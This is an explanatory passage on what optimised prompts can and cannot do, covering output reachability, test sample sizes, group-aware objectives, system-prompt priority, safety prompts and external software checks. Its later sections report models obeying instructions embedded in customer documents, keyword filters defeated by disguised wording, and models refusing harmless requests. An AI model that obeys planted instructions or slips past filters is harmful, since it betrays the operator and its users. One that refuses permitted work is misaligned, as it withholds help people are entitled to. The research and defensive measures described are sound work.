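Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, asked which outputs a prompt can produce, using ideas from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. Given a text $x_0$, an output $y$ is reachable if some prompt placed before $x_0$ makes the model produce $y$. Let $R^k(x_0)$ be the set of outputs reachable with at most $k$ word-pieces. A model is *k-ε controllable* on a collection of text-output pairs if

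$$\Pr\big[y \notin R^k(x_0)\big] \le \epsilon$$

In one study, researchers tried to make three open models produce a chosen next token after passages from Wikipedia, using prompts of at most ten tokens. They could produce the token that actually came next in the passage over 97% of the time, and the 75 tokens the model originally ranked most likely at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn from the whole vocabulary, the success rate for Falcon-7B was 46%. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely. The success rates are lower bounds, because the search may have missed prompts that work.

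Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how far a prompt can steer a single attention layer. A target output is unreachable if the input text alone puts the layer's output further from the target than $k$ prompt tokens can correct. The correction can grow at most in proportion to $k$. Calculating the limit requires the model's weights, so someone with only black-box access can't use it.

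The high percentages overstate what such an operator can do. The search for longer prompts used gradients, and nothing required the prompts to be readable. The experiments also covered only one word-piece of output, with the model's randomness turned off. Most importantly, each passage could have its own prompt. The support company needs one prompt that works for all its messages, which is much harder:

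$$\forall x\ \exists u:\ u \text{ works on } x \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \exists u\ \forall x:\ u \text{ works on } x$$

There are $4^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{6021}$, ways to sort 10,000 messages into four queues, but a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces allows only $10^{5L}$ prompts of length $L$. Prompts shorter than about 1,200 pieces therefore can't produce every possible sorting. The company wants one sensible sorting, which a few rules may describe, so this limit matters mainly if its policy consists of arbitrary exceptions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can give every possible set of answers using prompts of practical length. They also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method can always find it.

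The operator can still measure reach by sampling. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat the model as a black box, try randomly drawn inputs and record the results. With $N$ possible outcomes, they need at least $N$ samples and at least

$$m = \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

to be confident, with error probability $\delta$, of seeing every outcome that occurs with probability $p$ or more. For four queues and $p = \delta = 0.05$, that takes 86 prompts. If none of 86 instructions from a proposer sends a certain fraud report to the right queue, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such instructions would. A search might still find one of the rare ones. Cheng and colleagues found that models were seldom fully controllable even on simple tasks, and that the results varied a lot with the model and the task.

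### Teaching facts and eliciting skills

*Beyond Elicitation* (2025) argues that most prompt optimisers only reword instructions to bring out abilities the model already has, and instead proposes adding missing knowledge to the prompt. Models can use such knowledge, though not reliably. For *CL-bench* (2026), Dou, Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on material the models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as the laws of a fictional country. Without the material, a model solved under 1% of the tasks. With it, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7%, the best result among ten models. Current models are stronger, so that score is out of date, but the difference shows that a model can learn something new from text in its context. The models did worst when they had to work out a rule from data or a simulation, solving 11.8% of those tasks on average.

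This is compatible with the experiments on small transformers. The prompt supplies the facts, and the model learns during training how to apply them. An optimised prompt is therefore well suited to teaching local policy, such as the company's refund rule, but much less likely to help a small model that can't do the reasoning the policy requires.

### What a clean test can show

A prompt changes how likely outputs are, but it doesn't rule any out. The last step of a model's calculation gives every word-piece in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so, as Wahi points out, every output remains possible unless the software that picks the words excludes it. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, observed this in models that wrongly refused harmless requests. Words that would have begun a proper answer were still among the candidates. Similarly, the instruction "Never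 promise a refund" makes such promises rarer but can't guarantee that there will be none.

How rare they become is a matter for testing. Suppose the company runs its final prompt on 50 fresh messages and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of a clean result is $(1-q)^{50}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

so the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 5.8%. At 10,000 messages a month, that still allows 580 failures. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need

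$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0001)} \approx 30{,}000$$

messages without a single failure. With one failure, it would need about 47,000. If an employee who earns $30 an hour takes 30 seconds to check each message, the 30,000 checks cost $7,500.

The calculation assumes that the messages are a random sample of live traffic and that the checker detects every failure. If the checker misses half of them, the company needs twice as many messages. The company also has to start again if the provider changes the model.

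The company can test fewer messages by choosing the kind where a failure would matter. Suppose 2% of messages are fraud reports, and the only serious failure is sending one to the wrong queue. An overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then corresponds to 1 in 200 among fraud reports. To show that the rate is no higher than this, the company needs about 600 correctly handled fraud reports instead of 30,000 ordinary messages. It would have to collect the reports from old records, and the result wouldn't cover other kinds of serious failure.

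### Average, worst-group and constrained objectives

The validation objective from the start of the search gives little weight to rare failures, however serious they are. Suppose the search has found two prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy on other messages | Accuracy on fraud reports | Average accuracy | Misrouted fraud reports per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 94.1% | 100 |
| B | 93% | 96% | 93.1% | 8 |

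The average favours A. A worst-group objective instead scores each prompt by its weakest kind of message. If $V_g(p)$ is the accuracy of prompt $p$ on kind $g$, the search maximises

$$\min_g V_g(p)$$

which favours B. A constrained objective adds a floor to the average, as the guard metric in *SPEAR* does:

$$\text{maximise } V(p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\text{fraud}}(p) \ge 0.95$$

This also selects B, but the two objectives can select different prompts. Suppose account messages are so ambiguous that no prompt gets more than 80% of them right. As long as accuracy on fraud reports and every other group stays above that on account messages, the worst-group score depends only on account messages. A prompt that gained a point there would score higher even if it lost accuracy on all the other groups. The worst-group objective suits an operator who cares equally about each group, for example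 when the groups are customers who write in different languages. The constrained objective is better if one kind of error is much more harmful, because the operator can set the floor according to the harm.

Both objectives need enough examples of each group. A test set of 100 messages would contain about two fraud reports, and getting both right is compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. The company would need at least 59 fresh fraud reports, all handled correctly, to be 95% confident that the prompt meets the 95% floor.

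### Text that competes with the system prompt

A transformer receives the system prompt, the customer's message, any retrieved documents and its own earlier replies as one sequence. Its architecture doesn't separate them, as Petrov and colleagues note. Providers train models to give the system prompt priority, but this learned behaviour can fail.

*Who is In Charge?* (2025) describes a test in which the system prompt allowed only English and the user asked for a blog post entirely in French. The model began with a long passage in French and then drifted into English. When the languages were swapped, it wrote in French, as the system prompt now required. The model may simply have favoured French, so the second result alone would not show that it was obeying the system prompt. A test of which instruction takes priority should therefore include both versions of the conflict.

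*Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, found mixed evidence on how reliably models follow them. Some studies report that explicit priorities keep behaviour consistent, even over long interactions. Others found only moderate accuracy when instructions conflict, and one found that models sometimes followed lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority ones. Adding more guidelines could also make outputs less stable. This is a concern for prompts that gain a rule in every round of a search.

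Telling a model to follow instructions doesn't seem to help much. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), a system prompt that did this didn't improve performance, and some persona prompts lowered a measure of reliability by up to 8.2%.

Evidence on long conversations is also mixed. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models kept track of key facts and instructions over hundreds of noisy turns. But it mostly tested recall of facts, and a model may be able to repeat a rule it no longer follows. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) makes this distinction and proposes a test for whether remembered constraints still affect behaviour.

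*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes 199 records of coding agents at work. In 1,705 visible passages of reasoning, the agents never mentioned guidance from a system prompt twenty turns earlier. This is weak evidence that they ignored the guidance, because a model can follow an instruction without mentioning it. The company could test adherence directly by placing the same customer message at turn 1 and turn 50 and comparing the answers.

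### What safety prompts do to harmful and harmless requests

Operators also use system prompts to make models refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses everything would do perfectly on harmful requests alone, so a useful test includes harmless ones as well. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate two ways in which a prompt can change refusals. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless ones, and $z$ the function that converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Then

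$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

A higher $d'$ means the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower $c$ means it refuses more readily, whatever the request.

The study tested eight kinds of hand-written system prompt, at three levels of detail, on 13 models. The prompts mostly changed $c$, which averaged 0.55 with prompts that encouraged direct answers and 0.30 with prompts that encouraged refusal. This shift was in the same direction in every model. More detailed prompts also lowered $c$, from 0.51 for vague instructions to 0.36 for explicit ones with a rule for uncertain cases, while $d'$ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41. For a model with these average values, moving from vague to explicit instructions would raise refusals of harmful requests from 75% to 80%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4.6% to 5.8%. The choice of model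 affected $d'$ far more than the choice of prompt did.

Most of this evidence comes from ten open models, because the three frontier models answered only 28 to 30 of the requests used for this comparison. The automatic judge's labels are also imperfect, as a person agreed with them on 69% of 105 replies.

In the same experiments, prompts that told the model to put system instructions first raised the share of replies that visibly did so from 1.3% to 9.1%. The model may have obeyed in some of the other 91% too, because the judge saw only the reply and could have labelled obedience that didn't show in the text as ordinary compliance.

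*PsychoSafe* (2026) shows a similar trade-off with a longer prompt, written to make refusals psychologically informed. On Qwen3.5-27B, the prompt raised the safety score on harmful requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 13.2% to 24.0%. If the safety score is the share of harmful requests refused, $d'$ rose only from 1.34 to 1.50, while $c$ fell from 0.45 to about zero. A version of the model fine-tuned for the same purpose refused only 3.6% of harmless requests.

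People wrote all of these prompts by hand, so a search that scores prompts on both kinds of request might do better. *SafeTune* (2026) searches for combinations of system prompts and generation settings that make answers less harmful while keeping them relevant. *SafeEvolve* (2026) uses a meta-prompt to instruct the proposer to avoid broad refusals, preserve legitimate tasks and include a note on how to undo each edit.

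Khan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed results in *Enmo Safety*. Their search edits a safety prompt and a set of rules in the surrounding software. It accepts an edit if unsafe behaviour doesn't rise, refusals of harmless requests stay within a small tolerance, and at least one of the two improves. They ran the search on Claude Haiku 4.5 and then tested the result on GPT-5.3-Codex. The table gives percentages on 150 test items.

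| Behaviour | Haiku, no safeguards | Haiku, after search | Codex, no safeguards | Codex, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions inside a customer's document | 8.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Complied with a harmful request | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 10.7 |
| Refused a harmless request | 25.2 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

None of the overall differences was statistically significant. The hand-written prompt that the search started from had already achieved the figures in the first row, so the search didn't produce that improvement. That prompt marks outside documents as data that the model shouldn't obey. The search added two clauses to reduce refusals, one of which told the model not to refuse on general legal grounds if a request fell outside the listed kinds of harm. Khan and colleagues concluded that clauses like this act as permissions. Unnecessary refusals weren't a problem with Codex,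 so the clauses could only do harm there.

The constraint was sound, but little data supported it. The program accepted the second clause because one unsafe reply out of about 90 had disappeared, which could easily happen by chance.

Khan and colleagues then required edits to pass on both models. On 290 unused items, the resulting version reduced unsafe behaviour from 2.8% to 0.5% on Haiku and from 2.3% to 1.9% on Codex, but again neither reduction was statistically significant. In a further test on six models, unsafe behaviour fell significantly on two, from 12.9% to 7.1% and from 10.2% to 3.6%, though neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing six models. Simply marking documents as data stopped all six models from obeying instructions embedded in them.

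### Provider training and checks outside the model

Prompts make up for some of these limits because the operator can read and test each version, and restore the old one within minutes if the new one causes trouble. Khan and colleagues' program saves each version and can restore it exactly. Restoring a prompt doesn't bring back the old behaviour if the provider has since changed the model, and it can't undo a refund that the model has already promised.

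Training works better than prompting when the model lacks a skill or can't tell two kinds of request apart. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, and compared it with one trained to refuse. The new model was safer on requests with unclear intent, about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones, and more helpful on all three. This training improved safety and helpfulness together, while a system prompt mostly improves one at the expense of the other. But operators of closed models depend on the provider for such training, now that customer fine-tuning is becoming less available.

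Ordinary software outside the model can rule out an action, which neither prompts nor training can do. If the refund program rejects any payment above $50 that a person hasn't approved, the model can't issue a larger refund on its own unless the program has a bug. Such checks work well for actions, data access and output formats, but badly when the software has to judge meaning. In Khan and colleagues' tests, attacks that triggered the keyword rules had about the same unsafe rate as those that didn't, and disguised wording cut the share of attacks that the rules recognised from 38.7% to 0.4%. A second model could judge meaning better, but it would also make mistakes.

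The company could use its prompt to explain which queue handles fraud and add a separate program that alerts a person whenever a message mentions an unrecognised payment. Prompt B misroutes 8 of the 200 fraud reports that arrive each month. If the program catches 80% of fraud reports and its errors are unrelated to the prompt's, only one or two reports a month would be both misrouted and missed by the program. The benefit would be smaller if both failed on the same messages, such as those from customers who describe a theft without mentioning a payment.
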